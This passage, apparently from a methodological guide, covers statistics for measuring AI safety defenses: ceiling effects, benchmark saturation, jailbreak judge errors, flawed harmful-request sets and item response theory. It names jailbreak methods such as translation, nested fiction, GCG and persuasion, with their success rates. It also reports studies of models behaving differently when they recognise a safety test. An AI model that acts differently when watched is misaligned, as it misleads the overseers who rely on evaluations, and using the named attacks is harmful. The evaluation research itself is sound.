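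The test leaves little doubt when the effect is large. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), a study of a defense for agents, ran 1,050 attack tasks with and without the defense. The attack succeeded only without the defense on 385 tasks and only with it on 11. Those 11, which a comparison of the two overall rates would have hidden, are worth examining because they may be due to chance or the defense may have created a new weakness.

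Pairing results by prompt can't reveal a difference when every result is at the floor or ceiling. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how much credit a guardrail deserves for refusals, compared two versions of the same 100 attack prompts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, one type of attack failed on every prompt in both versions, so no prompt's outcome differed between them. Another type of attack on the same model succeeded on 52% of prompts in one version and 28% in the other, a difference too large to be chance.

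When there are too few data for a firm answer, a Bayesian calculation can still estimate the probability that one model is more robust than another. Bowyer and colleagues start by treating every failure rate as equally likely and then update on the results. For models A and B, with 1 and 0 failures in 100, this gives a 75% probability that B is more robust. The starting assumption matters when failure rates are near 0% or 100%, and another standard choice gives 82%. Either figure might be a reasonable basis for choosing between two otherwise equal products, but neither is strong evidence that B is safer.

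### An index of saturation

These checks compare two defenses. Someone choosing a benchmark may instead want to know whether it can still separate the leading models as a group. Akhtar and colleagues turn this into a number between 0 and 1. They take the best score on a benchmark, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and divide the gap by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n_eff).

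The saturation index is exp(−R²). It is 1 when the top five scores are identical and falls towards 0 as they spread out. The researchers call saturation high from 0.7, very high from 0.9, low below 0.3 and very low below 0.01.

n_eff is an effective sample size, and by default it is the square root of the number of items. If a safety benchmark has 1,000 items, the default n_eff is about 32. When the best model scores 99.5% and the fifth best 98.5%, the standard error is then 2.5 percentage points, R is 0.40 and the index is 0.85, which means high saturation. With n_eff set to 1,000, the standard error is 0.44 points, R is 2.25 and the index is 0.006, which means very low saturation.

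The researchers chose the square root for convenience, because benchmarks range from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands and the largest would otherwise dominate the results. They did not base it on an estimate of how much the items overlap. A correction for shared templates might cut 1,000 items to 500 or 300, but would rarely cut them to 32, the approximate square root of 1,000.

But using the full number can understate saturation, because the best and fifth-best models are picked after the scores are in. If five models were equally robust, the top score would still be about 1.6 standard errors above the bottom one on average, by luck alone. A gap of that size gives an index of 0.07, so the full-sample version would often give a low saturation index for five models with no real difference between them. For the same reason, the gap of 2.25 standard errors in the example is weaker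 evidence of a real difference than it seems. It would pass the usual threshold of 1.96 for two models chosen in advance, but the threshold for the highest and lowest of five is about 2.7.

When Akhtar and colleagues replaced the square root of the sample size with the full sample size, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of benchmarks kept their label. The index for MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems on which the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, fell from 0.92 to 0.14. The index is therefore reasonable for comparing how crowded benchmarks are at the top, but the reported count of 29 saturated benchmarks out of 60 depends heavily on using the square root. For a tester with item-level results for two particular defenses, a paired test is a better choice than the index.

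The formula also has no term for closeness to 100%, because it uses the best observed score as the ceiling. LiveBench gets an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. The researchers interpret this as a sign of stagnation rather than of a solved task.

### What slowed saturation and what did not

To find out why some benchmarks take longer to saturate, Akhtar and colleagues collected candidate benchmarks from 61 model reports by large developers and from highly cited papers, then recorded the features of the 60 they kept. Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. About 43% of benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with about 55% of those more than five years old, although this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Larger test sets had lower saturation, partly because of how the index is calculated. More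 items reduce the standard error, which lowers the index for the same gap in scores.

Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of similar age. Several popular remedies made no clear difference:

- keeping the test items private
- asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice
- avoiding templates
- covering several languages, once the researchers allowed for the youth of the multilingual benchmarks

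The finding on private items is weak, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Nearly all of the 60 measure abilities such as mathematics, coding and reading rather than safety. AIR-Bench is a rare exception that tests whether models refuse requests that regulations and company policies prohibit. Private items may matter more in safety testing, where a developer can train a model to refuse the exact attacks in a public set.

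### A score near the ceiling can still be informative

Scores above 97% can still show a useful difference between models. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 reports that, on requests that break Anthropic's rules, Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses 98.76% of the time (±0.29) and its predecessor, Opus 4, 97.27% of the time (±0.43). Anthropic called this improvement of 1.49 percentage points slight, but the failure rates were 1.24% and 2.73%, so the newer model failed less than half as often.

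The gap is too large to be due to chance. It is about 5.6 standard errors if the margins are 95% intervals, and 2.9 if they are single standard errors. The margins also imply well over a thousand responses per model, so this test could detect a halving that a set of 300 prompts would probably have missed. Anthropic had refreshed a small part of the prompts since the release of Opus 4, so the results are directly comparable only if both models received the same version.

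Another result in the same document is uninformative. On harmless requests, Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% (±0.09) and Opus 4 refused 0.05% (±0.07). The margins overlap almost completely, and both extend below zero, again because of the normal interval. Anthropic sensibly described the two models as comparable. High scores can separate two models if the gap between them is large relative to its error, however close the scores are to 100%.

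### The interaction trap

Ceiling effects cause a subtler mistake when testers try to work out which models a defense helps most. Suppose a developer tests a weak model and a strong model on 500 harmful requests each, with and without the same safety instruction.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate before | 60% | 96% |
| Refusal rate after | 82% | 99% |
| Gain in percentage points | 22 | 3 |
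| Gain in logits | 1.11 | 1.42 |
| Failure rate divided by | 2.2 | 4 |

In percentage points, the instruction helps the weak model about seven times as much as the strong one, and the difference between the gains is more than six standard errors. This doesn't show that safety instructions mainly help weak models, because the strong model started at 96% and could not have gained more than 4 points. In logits, the strong model gained slightly more, and the difference between the gains is about 0.6 standard errors, well within chance.

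Statisticians call this kind of difference an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one thing (here the instruction) depends on another (here the model). *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) calls an interaction *removable* if it disappears when the outcome is converted to another scale. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, demonstrates this with 1,000 simulated data points in which the effects of two causes add up on a logarithmic scale. An analysis on that scale finds no interaction, but one on the original scale finds a significant interaction in the same data. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a paper on statistical models of social networks, calls interactions "mechanical" when they result only from the bend in the logistic curve.

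Percentages are still the right scale for some decisions, such as choosing which model to protect. If each model faces a million harmful requests like those in the test, the instruction prevents about 220,000 harmful answers from the weak model and 30,000 from the strong one. A company that can protect only one of them should therefore protect the weak one.

The logit scale is better suited to a different question, whether the instruction works equally well on both models given their starting points. Even there it can mislead, because the right scale depends on how the defense works. Suppose the instruction is replaced with a filter that catches three quarters of harmful answers, whichever model wrote them. The weak model's failure rate falls from 40% to 10% and the strong model's from 4% to 1%. The weak model improves more in both percentage points (30 against 3) and logits (1.79 against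 1.42), even though the filter is equally effective on both models. Only the ratio of failure rates reflects this, falling by a factor of 4 for each model.

A tester should therefore choose the scale to fit the question before seeing the results, and publish all four rates so that readers can try other scales. Some conclusions don't depend on the scale. If the instruction had raised the weak model from 60% to 82% and lowered the strong one from 96% to 93%, the strong model's result would be a loss on any scale that keeps higher scores higher. When both scores move in the same direction, a harder set of requests, on which the strong model starts nearer 60%, gives it room to improve and makes the comparison depend much less on the scale.

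## Ruling out extremes produced by the test itself

An attack success rate (ASR) near 0% or 100% can come from a fault in the test. If the tester responds by adding items, the next version will have the same fault. Confidence intervals don't reveal these faults because they reflect only random variation, and a judge that misreads a certain kind of reply will misread it in every run. The table lists the usual faults, the direction in which each one moves the ASR, and a quick way to check for it.

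| Fault | Effect on the ASR | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The judge counts useless replies as harmful | Too high | Read the replies marked as successes |
| The judge misses harmful replies | Too low | Give the judge replies already known to be harmful |
| The items contain obvious warning words | Too low | Reword the items without changing their aim |
| The items ask for things the model may provide | Too high | Compare each item with the policy |
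| The attack is outdated or broken | Too low | Run it on a model known to be weak |
| The model can't do what the item asks | Too low | Give it a harmless task of the same kind |
| The model recognizes the test | Usually too low | Run the same items with and without signs of a test |

### One set of replies, three judges

The choice of judge alone can move a score from one end of the scale to the other. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using 50 requests from AdvBench. They scored the replies in three ways:

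- *Keyword matching* counts a reply as a success for the attacker if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases.
- A *classifier*, trained on people's preferences between pairs of replies, gives each reply a risk score.
- A *rubric judge*, the language model Qwen3-30B, follows the written scoring rules of StrongReject, which cover whether a reply refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is.

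The table gives the mean ASR over the three models.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Refinement by another model (PAIR) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Optimized suffix (GCG) | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
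| Genetic search (AutoDAN) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Harmful examples in the prompt (ICA) | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

The attempt budgets ranged from one reply per request to 25, so the columns are easier to compare than the rows.

The translation attack puts each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, translates the replies into English and keeps the best of the four. It ranks first under keyword matching and last under the rubric judge. Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's replies and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. These replies contain no refusal phrase, but they don't help the attacker.

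Neither of those judges is useful for comparing the three models under this attack. Keyword matching gives Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3 ASRs of 92%, 100% and 96%, and the rubric judge gives them 2%, 6% and 0%. The classifier gives 50%, 80% and 58%, but scores in the middle of the scale don't prove that a judge is measuring harm. The classifier counted 40 of 50 Vicuna replies as harmful, and 31 of those 50 were translations of the request, so at least 21 of the 40 contained no answer.

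A tester also cannot solve the problem by choosing the strictest judge, because no judge is strictest throughout. Nested fiction had a success rate of zero under the classifier but 37.3% under the rubric judge. The rubric judge seems the most believable of the three, but Nguyen and colleagues did not check it against human labels, and the model behind it also helped write or select the prompts for two of the attacks.

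The ranking of the models changed less from judge to judge than the ranking of the attacks. Averaged over all eight attacks, Llama 2 had the lowest ASR and Vicuna the highest under every judge, although the classifier put Llama 2 only three points below Qwen3. A flawed judge may therefore still rank defenses correctly when the differences between them are large and the attacks are varied. It is least reliable when one attack produces an unusual kind of reply.

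The way attempts were allotted to each attack also affected the results. On Vicuna, rewriting first had an ASR of 64% under the rubric judge, and nested fiction had 32%. Rewriting had five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while nested fiction had a single reply. The researchers then allowed each attack at most five replies, which left rewriting with one search. Rewriting fell to 16% and nested fiction rose to 66%. The researchers changed the number of searches and the number of replies together, so the separate effect of each is unknown. They also did not repeat the runs to measure the role of chance.

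Even without an attack, sampling many replies per request and scoring them with a lax judge can turn a floor into a ceiling. Llama 2 refused all 50 plain requests when asked once, and all three judges put its ASR at 0%. With 100 replies per request, the ASR was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the rubric judge. One of the researchers read the replies and informally estimated 42%. Part of the rise was therefore real, but by that estimate, keyword matching counted more than half of the requests as successes only because of replies, such as incoherent text, that happened to avoid the refusal phrases.

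### False alarms put a floor under the ASR

A judge with a low error rate can still hide the difference between two strong defenses. Nguyen and colleagues and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, both give the formula:

reported ASR = d × t + f × (1 − t),

where t is the true ASR, d is the share of real successes that the judge detects and f is its false-alarm rate, the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the results are as follows.

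| True ASR | Reported ASR |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 10.8% |
| 50% | 46.0% |
| 100% | 90.0% |

The judge has created an artificial floor of 2% and ceiling of 90% on the reported ASR. A defense that fails 1% of the time appears only slightly worse than one that fails 0.1% of the time, even though it fails ten times as often. By the sample-size formula used earlier, separating the two would take about 1,060 trials per defense with a perfect judge and about 6,060 with this one. The reported ASR of a perfect defense would not fall below 2% however many trials were run.

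Real judges may have higher false-alarm rates than that. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six published judges with human labels on two sets of replies. The most accurate, JADES, had false-alarm rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. It splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answers separately. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives one overall verdict, agreed with people on 85.5% of the replies in one set, but people had labeled about 35% of the successes it reported there as failures.

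These rates probably overstate the problem for a strong defense. One of Mu's two sets contains no refusals, only replies that are hard to classify, whereas a strong defense mostly produces plain refusals. JADES may also have had an advantage, because its designers built the other set. A tester therefore needs to measure the false-alarm rate on replies from the defense being tested rather than borrow a figure from a paper.

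With known error rates, a tester can turn the formula around:

t = (reported ASR − f) / (d − f).

Near the floor, the estimate of the true ASR depends heavily on the judge's false-alarm rate. If the reported ASR is 2.9% and the false-alarm rate is between 1.5% and 2.5%, the true ASR could be anything from 0.5% to 1.6%, before allowing for chance. Having people read every reply that the judge marks as a success is usually better. In 1,000 trials with a true ASR of 1%, there would be about 29 of these, 9 real and 20 false, which would take an hour or two to read. Missed successes are harder to find by reading, since there would be about one among the other 971 replies. To estimate how often the judge misses successes, the tester can mix known harmful replies into its input and count how many it marks as successes.

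False alarms inflate the measured attack success rate (ASR) much more when each request gets many attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of failed replies and scores 50 replies per request, the measured ASR could be about 39.5% even if no attack succeeds.

Judges can also make different errors on different systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge labels about 80% of each system's replies correctly. But its errors are mostly false alarms on one system and mostly missed successes on the other, so the reported ASRs are 60% and 46%. They also cite a real case in which two judges often marked one type of safe reply from Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Testers should therefore publish the judge's false-alarm and missed-success rates for each defense, not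 just its overall accuracy.

### Items that are too obvious, or not harmful

Many harmful requests in public test sets contain phrases such as "without getting caught", which someone with a real plan would have little reason to type. A model can score well on such requests by reacting to the wording. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to rewrite the requests without the loaded words while keeping their aim. On AdvBench, the mean attack success rate over ten models rose from 3.86% to 87.54% after the rewriting. On HarmBench, the mean rose from 10.55% to 79.10%.

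Besides removing trigger words, the rewriting moved many requests into a game world or another invented setting, and the nested-fiction results above suggest that fiction is itself an attack. To find out how much the wording alone contributed, a tester would need one version with the loaded words in a fictional setting and another with neutral words in a real one. GPT-5.1 also judged the replies to its own rewritten requests, although it counted a reply as a success only if it was both unsafe and usable in the real world, a stricter rule than the one for the original requests. Despite these limitations, an ASR of 4% on AdvBench is still poor evidence about how a model will treat a carefully phrased request.

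The original items also hid differences between models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had an ASR of 0% on AdvBench. Their ASRs on the rewritten items were 81.2% and 95.7%, a gap of nearly five standard errors. The new scores are better for ranking these two models, but they cluster near the top of the scale, with all ten models between about 80% and 96%.

Golchin and Wetter found many near-copies in AdvBench as well and kept only 207 of its 520 requests. If near-copies always produce the same result, an attack's failure on all 520 requests shows only that its true ASR is below about 1.4%. If the 520 prompts were independent, the bound would be 0.57%.

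Some sets have the opposite fault and include requests that a model is free to answer. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks. Even without an attack, the reported ASR was 31% for Llama 2 and 52% for Vicuna, and it reached 80 to 94% in categories such as adult content. One adult-content prompt asked how to use adult dating apps successfully. The researchers judged that only one of the ten prompts on political activities clearly violated OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. When a request is allowed, a high ASR means that the model is being helpful, and a defense that lowers it is just refusing more harmless requests.

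A high attack success rate (ASR) on plain requests is a reason to read the test items before blaming the defense. If the ASR is low, the tester can reword a sample of the items by hand, without adding a fictional framing or any other attack, and check whether the refusals continue.

### Attacks that no longer work and models that can't answer

Once developers have trained their models against a well-known attack, it may fail against all of them, and the resulting tie near 0% is weak evidence of how they would fare against a new one. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the attack that puts harmful examples in the prompt had an ASR of 0% on Llama 2 and 2% on Qwen3 under the rubric judge, while the genetic search had an ASR of 0% and 46%. Qwen3 also did worse against the genetic search under the other two judges.

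Trying the attack on a weak model first shows whether it works at all. The in-prompt examples succeeded on 44% of requests against Vicuna, so the attack was running properly but too weak for the other two models. If it had failed on Vicuna too, the tester should have suspected a fault such as a wrongly formatted prompt or replies cut off too early.

This check can't show that a low ASR would stay low under an attack adapted to the defense, and for most of the 12 published defenses discussed earlier, the ASR did not stay low under such attacks.

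A model may also fail to give a harmful answer because it doesn't understand the request. The rubric judge's 2.7% for the translation attack could partly reflect how little Zulu or Guarani a small model knows. As with the zeros on the Army Beta, a tester can't tell from the score alone which explanation is right. Asking the model harmless questions in the same languages would help. If it can't answer those either, its low ASR isn't evidence that its defense works, and a more capable successor with the same safety training might give more harmful answers. Similarly, agents may fail to carry out a harmful task because it is too long for them.

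### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave more cautiously in a test than in ordinary use. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages. Adding a note before the request to tell the model it was in a formal safety test raised refusals by 13.8 percentage points on harmful requests and 3.9 on harmless ones. A 13.8-point increase could raise one defense's refusal rate on harmful requests from 85% to nearly 99% and another's from 92% to about 100%, putting both near the ceiling.

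The rise was particularly small for Gemma-3-27B in Telugu and Kannada, but the model already refused more than 91% of the harmful requests in those languages, so this may be another case of the interaction trap.

Those models were told about the test, which is different from noticing it. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) examined Qwen3-32B's reasoning on 55 prompts, chosen because they often led it to mention a test. It refused 79.8% of the time when it wrote that the user was testing its safety, 42.6% when it wrote that the user was testing its abilities, and 34.7% when it mentioned no test. This is only a correlation, and a blatantly harmful prompt might cause both the remark and the refusal. The researchers also found that inserting such remarks into the model's reasoning affected its answers, but the paper contradicts itself about the direction of the effect.

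*The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* reports that telling Claude Opus 4.7 that safety researchers would review its reply lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests by about 34 percentage points, while the same change raised qwen3-235B's rate by 22 points. On the prompts that accounted for most of this difference, neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning, so searching the reasoning for such mentions would have missed the effect.

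Little is known about how much the newest models change their behavior when they recognize a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but said little about how the model's behavior changed. Testers can get a rough estimate by running the same items with an explicit notice that they are a test, with no notice, and inside realistic conversations. If the gap between two defenses changes a lot across these three versions, the ordinary test score is not a sound basis for ranking them.

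### When two attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions under which comparing ASRs is meaningful. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, which they call *conceptual coherence*. Each rate must also be a valid measurement of its quantity, so the items must represent the harmful goals of interest and the judge's verdicts must match the intended definition of success.

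They apply the conditions to a comparison of two attacks on Llama 2-13B by Huang and colleagues, who reported an ASR of 89% for their own method and 31% for GCG, the optimized-suffix attack. Their own method varies the settings that control the randomness of a model's replies. Huang and colleagues generated one reply per request for GCG but 392 for their own method, eight at each of 49 settings, and then used a scoring model to pick the reply most likely to count as a success. The 31% therefore estimates how often a single reply succeeds, while the 89% estimates how often at least one of 392 does. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply would almost always succeed at least once in 392 replies.

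The comparison does not meet the first condition, and the difference in budgets could account for much of the gap. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 with 49 replies per request at every setting. The single-reply ASR stayed at around 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success rose as the replies became more varied. They suggest making the comparison fairer by giving GCG 392 tries too, using the prompts it produces during its search.

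The second condition is also in doubt, because the classifier may have had different error rates on the two attacks, even though it judged both. Huang and colleagues had noticed it counting some empty replies as harmful and filtered them out. Their method picks the best of 392 replies, so any remaining false alarms have far more chances to inflate its score. GCG's nonsense suffixes may produce muddled answers that the classifier mistakes for harmful ones, which would inflate GCG's score instead. Measuring these errors would require human labels for a sample of replies from each attack.

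If one developer reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 31% from single replies and another reported 89% from the attacker's best of 392 replies, a buyer might well choose the first defense, although the second could be far stronger. To compare them fairly, the buyer would need the result of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often leave out how they calculated the ASR, and that without detailed records such problems often cannot be corrected afterwards.

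## Placing defenses and test items on one scale with item response theory

An attack success rate (ASR) measures how many items a system failed, but not which ones. Item response theory (IRT) uses the full table of results, with a row for each system and a column for each item, to estimate how robust each system is and how hard each item is. Psychologists developed IRT for exams, and several groups have now applied it to AI safety tests. One group reports that IRT separates AI models whose raw scores bunch near 100%. It does separate some of them, mostly because their raw scores already differed by more than the percentages suggest.

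### From a table of results to a scale

Suppose four systems face five attacks. A 1 means that the system resisted the attack and a 0 means that it failed.

| System | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 | Attack 5 | Resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Attack 5 got past three systems and attack 2 got past one, so attack 5 looks harder to resist. Attack 2 is odd because it got past Y but not the weaker W.

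The simplest IRT model is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each system a robustness, θ (theta), and each item a difficulty, b. The probability that the system resists the attack is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

The item response model uses the logistic curve from the first section, with a separate difficulty for each item. A system resists an item half the time when the system's robustness equals the item's difficulty.

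The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, for each item:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Discrimination, *a*, determines how steep the curve is. Suppose one system is a unit below an item's difficulty and another is a unit above it. If *a* is 0.5, they resist 38% and 62% of the time. If *a* is 2.5, they resist 8% and 92% of the time, so a single result distinguishes them much better.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on testing AI systems by attacking them, applies the two-parameter model to attacks, with difficulty representing an attack's strength. The chapter recommends building a bank of attacks with known difficulties so that testers can place new systems on the same scale without repeating the whole exercise.

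### Estimating systems and items together

Neither the robustness values nor the item parameters are known in advance, so researchers estimate both from the same table. One way is to alternate:

1. Start with a rough robustness for each system, such as the logit of the share of attacks it resisted.
2. Treat those values as correct and find, for each item, the difficulty and discrimination that make its column of results most probable.
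3. Treat the item values as correct and find the robustness that makes each system's row most probable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The data don't fix the zero point or the unit of the scale. Adding 5 to every robustness and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every discrimination. Researchers therefore set the scale by convention, often by assuming that robustness has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Robustness values from different studies can't be compared unless the studies share some items or systems.

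AI tests have few test-takers and many questions, whereas exams usually have thousands of test-takers and a few dozen questions. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, estimated each item's two parameters from the passes and failures of only 24 models. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, cites a warning by Jiang and colleagues that even 30 test-takers are too few to recover item parameters well.

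In the table above, attack 3 got past only W, the weakest system. A steeper curve always fits that result better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. Attack 1 got past none of the systems, so its best-fitting difficulty is minus infinity.

The usual remedy is a *prior*, an assumption about which values are plausible before seeing the data. It keeps the estimates finite and pulls extreme ones toward more typical values. To measure how much this helps, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, split their models into two halves at random and fitted the two-parameter model to each half. They then took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and checked how much of it remained in the second. Adding priors raised that share from 28% to 68% on AdvBench and from 38% to 76% on HarmBench. Even with well over a hundred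 models, then, the highest discrimination estimates are partly due to chance.

### How much an item can reveal

IRT also shows how precisely a set of items can measure a given system. Let x be 1 if the system resists an item and 0 if it fails. The log-likelihood of that result is

x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P).

Its slope with respect to θ is a(x − P), and the slope itself falls at the rate a²P(1 − P). That rate is the item's *Fisher information*:

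I = a²P(1 − P).

High information means the likelihood has a sharp peak, so only a narrow range of robustness values fits the result well. If results are independent given robustness, the information from different items adds up, and the standard error of the robustness estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total.

P(1 − P) is largest when P is 50%, so an item gives the most information about systems whose robustness is near its difficulty. The table shows a test with 40 items, each with a discrimination of 1.5.

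| How far the items are below the system's level | Share of items resisted | Standard error with 40 items | Items needed for a standard error of 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 50% | 0.21 | 40 |
| 1 unit | 81.8% | 0.27 | about 70 |
| 2 units | 95.3% | 0.50 | about 220 |
| 3 units | 98.9% | 1.0 | about 920 |
| 4 units | 99.8% | 2.1 | about 4,050 |

In the first row, each item contributes 1.5² × 0.25 = 0.5625 units of information, so 40 items contribute 22.5 and the standard error is 1/√22.5, or 0.21. When the items are three units too easy, each contributes only 0.024 and the standard error is about 1.0. Two systems one unit apart would differ by more than three standard errors of the difference on the first test and by less than one on the second.

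The figure of 1.0 is also optimistic. A system that resists 98.9% of items has a 64% chance of resisting all 40. A perfect score gives no finite estimate unless the tester adds a prior.

Only harder items give a large improvement; more discriminating items don't solve this problem. For a system whose ability matches the items' difficulty, an item with a discrimination of 3 is four times as informative as one with 1.5. For a system three units above that level, it is about 22 times less informative, because its curve has flattened. At that distance, an item with a discrimination of only 0.8 would be twice as informative as the one with 1.5.

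### Do the estimates restore lost differences?

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for IRT at a ceiling. They fitted the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks, each with results from 29 to 82 models. Scores for four of the benchmarks came from HELM Safety, a public collection of results, and a reply counted as safe only if the judge put it in the highest safety category.

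On Anthropic Red Team, a benchmark of 1,000 hostile conversations written by people, 67 of the 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated robustness ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. On HarmBench, 19 models scored above 95%, and their estimates were also widely spread. Spagliardi and colleagues conclude that IRT ranks the safest models more finely. They give the example that models scoring 95.7% and 99.9% can be nearly five units apart in estimated robustness.

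On 1,000 items, scores of 95.7% and 99.9% mean 43 failures and 1 failure, a difference of about 6.5 standard errors, so the two scores are not really tied. The IRT estimates spread the scores out much as a logit does, and the logits can be calculated by hand. They are 3.1 and 6.9, a gap of 3.8. The IRT estimates help readers who would otherwise treat the two scores as equally good, but the information was already in the raw scores.

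Suppose two systems are closer, failing 3 and 1 of the 1,000 items. A paired test can't reach the usual significance threshold, because it needs at least six items on which the systems disagree and they disagree on at most four. Whether IRT can do any better depends on which IRT model the tester fits.

#### The Rasch model keeps the order of the raw scores

The best estimate of θ is the value at which the slope of the total log-likelihood is zero. In the Rasch model, this gives

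number of items resisted = sum of P over all items.

The right-hand side depends only on θ and the item difficulties, and it rises with θ. So if all the systems take the same items, a higher raw score always gives a higher estimate, and equal scores give equal estimates. X and Y both resisted three attacks, so the Rasch model gives them the same robustness estimate, even though Y resisted the harder attack 4 and X resisted the easier attack 2.

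#### The two-parameter model adds only weights

In the two-parameter model, the same step gives

sum of a over the items resisted = sum of aP over all items.

The raw count becomes a weighted count, with each item weighted by its discrimination. Difficulty still doesn't affect the ranking when all systems take the same items, so failing an easy item lowers a system's weighted count no more than failing a hard item with the same discrimination.

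The weights can break a tie, as they do here between X and Y. Attack 4 got past W and X and failed against Y and Z, while attack 2 got past Y and failed against the weaker W. Attack 4 therefore gets the higher discrimination, which puts Y ahead of X. But attack 4's discrimination is high partly because Y resisted it, so Y's own results helped create its lead. In a test with thousands of test-takers, no single one has much influence on the weights, but here there are only four, and Y's lead depends on one or two results.

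The weights are especially uncertain near a ceiling, even with many models. The top 67 models on Anthropic Red Team each failed fewer than 5% of the items, so the average item had fewer than 3.4 failures among them. An item's discrimination estimate then depends on which two or three models happened to fail it.

There are still good reasons to weight items. Some items in safety tests are badly worded or badly judged, and the two-parameter model can give them less influence. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each of the eight benchmarks they studied, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination in all of them. But the Rasch model scored better on seven of the eight by the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters. The researchers attributed this to the size of the penalty for 200 to 1,300 extra parameters per benchmark,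 with about 170 models, and kept the two-parameter model.

The weights rarely change the order much. Spagliardi and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.97 to 1.00 between the estimates and the raw scores. Bulut compared Rasch and two-parameter estimates for 166 runs of coding agents and found a correlation of 0.995. These figures cover both strong and weak systems, and two rankings can correlate at 0.97 overall while differing a good deal among the top ten.

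Such a difference would not show which ranking is right. Spagliardi and colleagues judge their method by how well it agrees with the full raw score, which cannot show that the estimates are more accurate than that score. A better check is whether the estimates predict results on other items. The research institute Ai2 tried this with a related IRT model in *BenchMIRT* (2026), and the plain average predicted models' ranking on held-out items slightly better. The IRT model was better at predicting individual results, getting 79% right compared with 70% for a method based on each model's average. For the best systems on a safety benchmark, the most useful check would be whether their order predicts their order under a stronger attack.

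#### A perfect score depends on the prior

System Z resisted every item, and a higher θ always makes that result more probable, so without a prior its best estimate is infinite. A prior makes the estimate finite, but the choice of prior then largely determines its value. The table shows the estimate for a system that resists all 40 items in a test, each with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1.5. The prior is a normal distribution centered on 0.

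| Standard deviation of the prior | Estimated robustness | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| No prior | infinite | none |

Every row uses the same data, so the narrow prior gives the smallest standard error by adding an assumption rather than evidence. It also makes the uninformative test from the earlier table look more precise. When the items are three units too easy, adding a prior with a standard deviation of 1 lowers the nominal standard error from 1.0 to 0.7 with no additional results.

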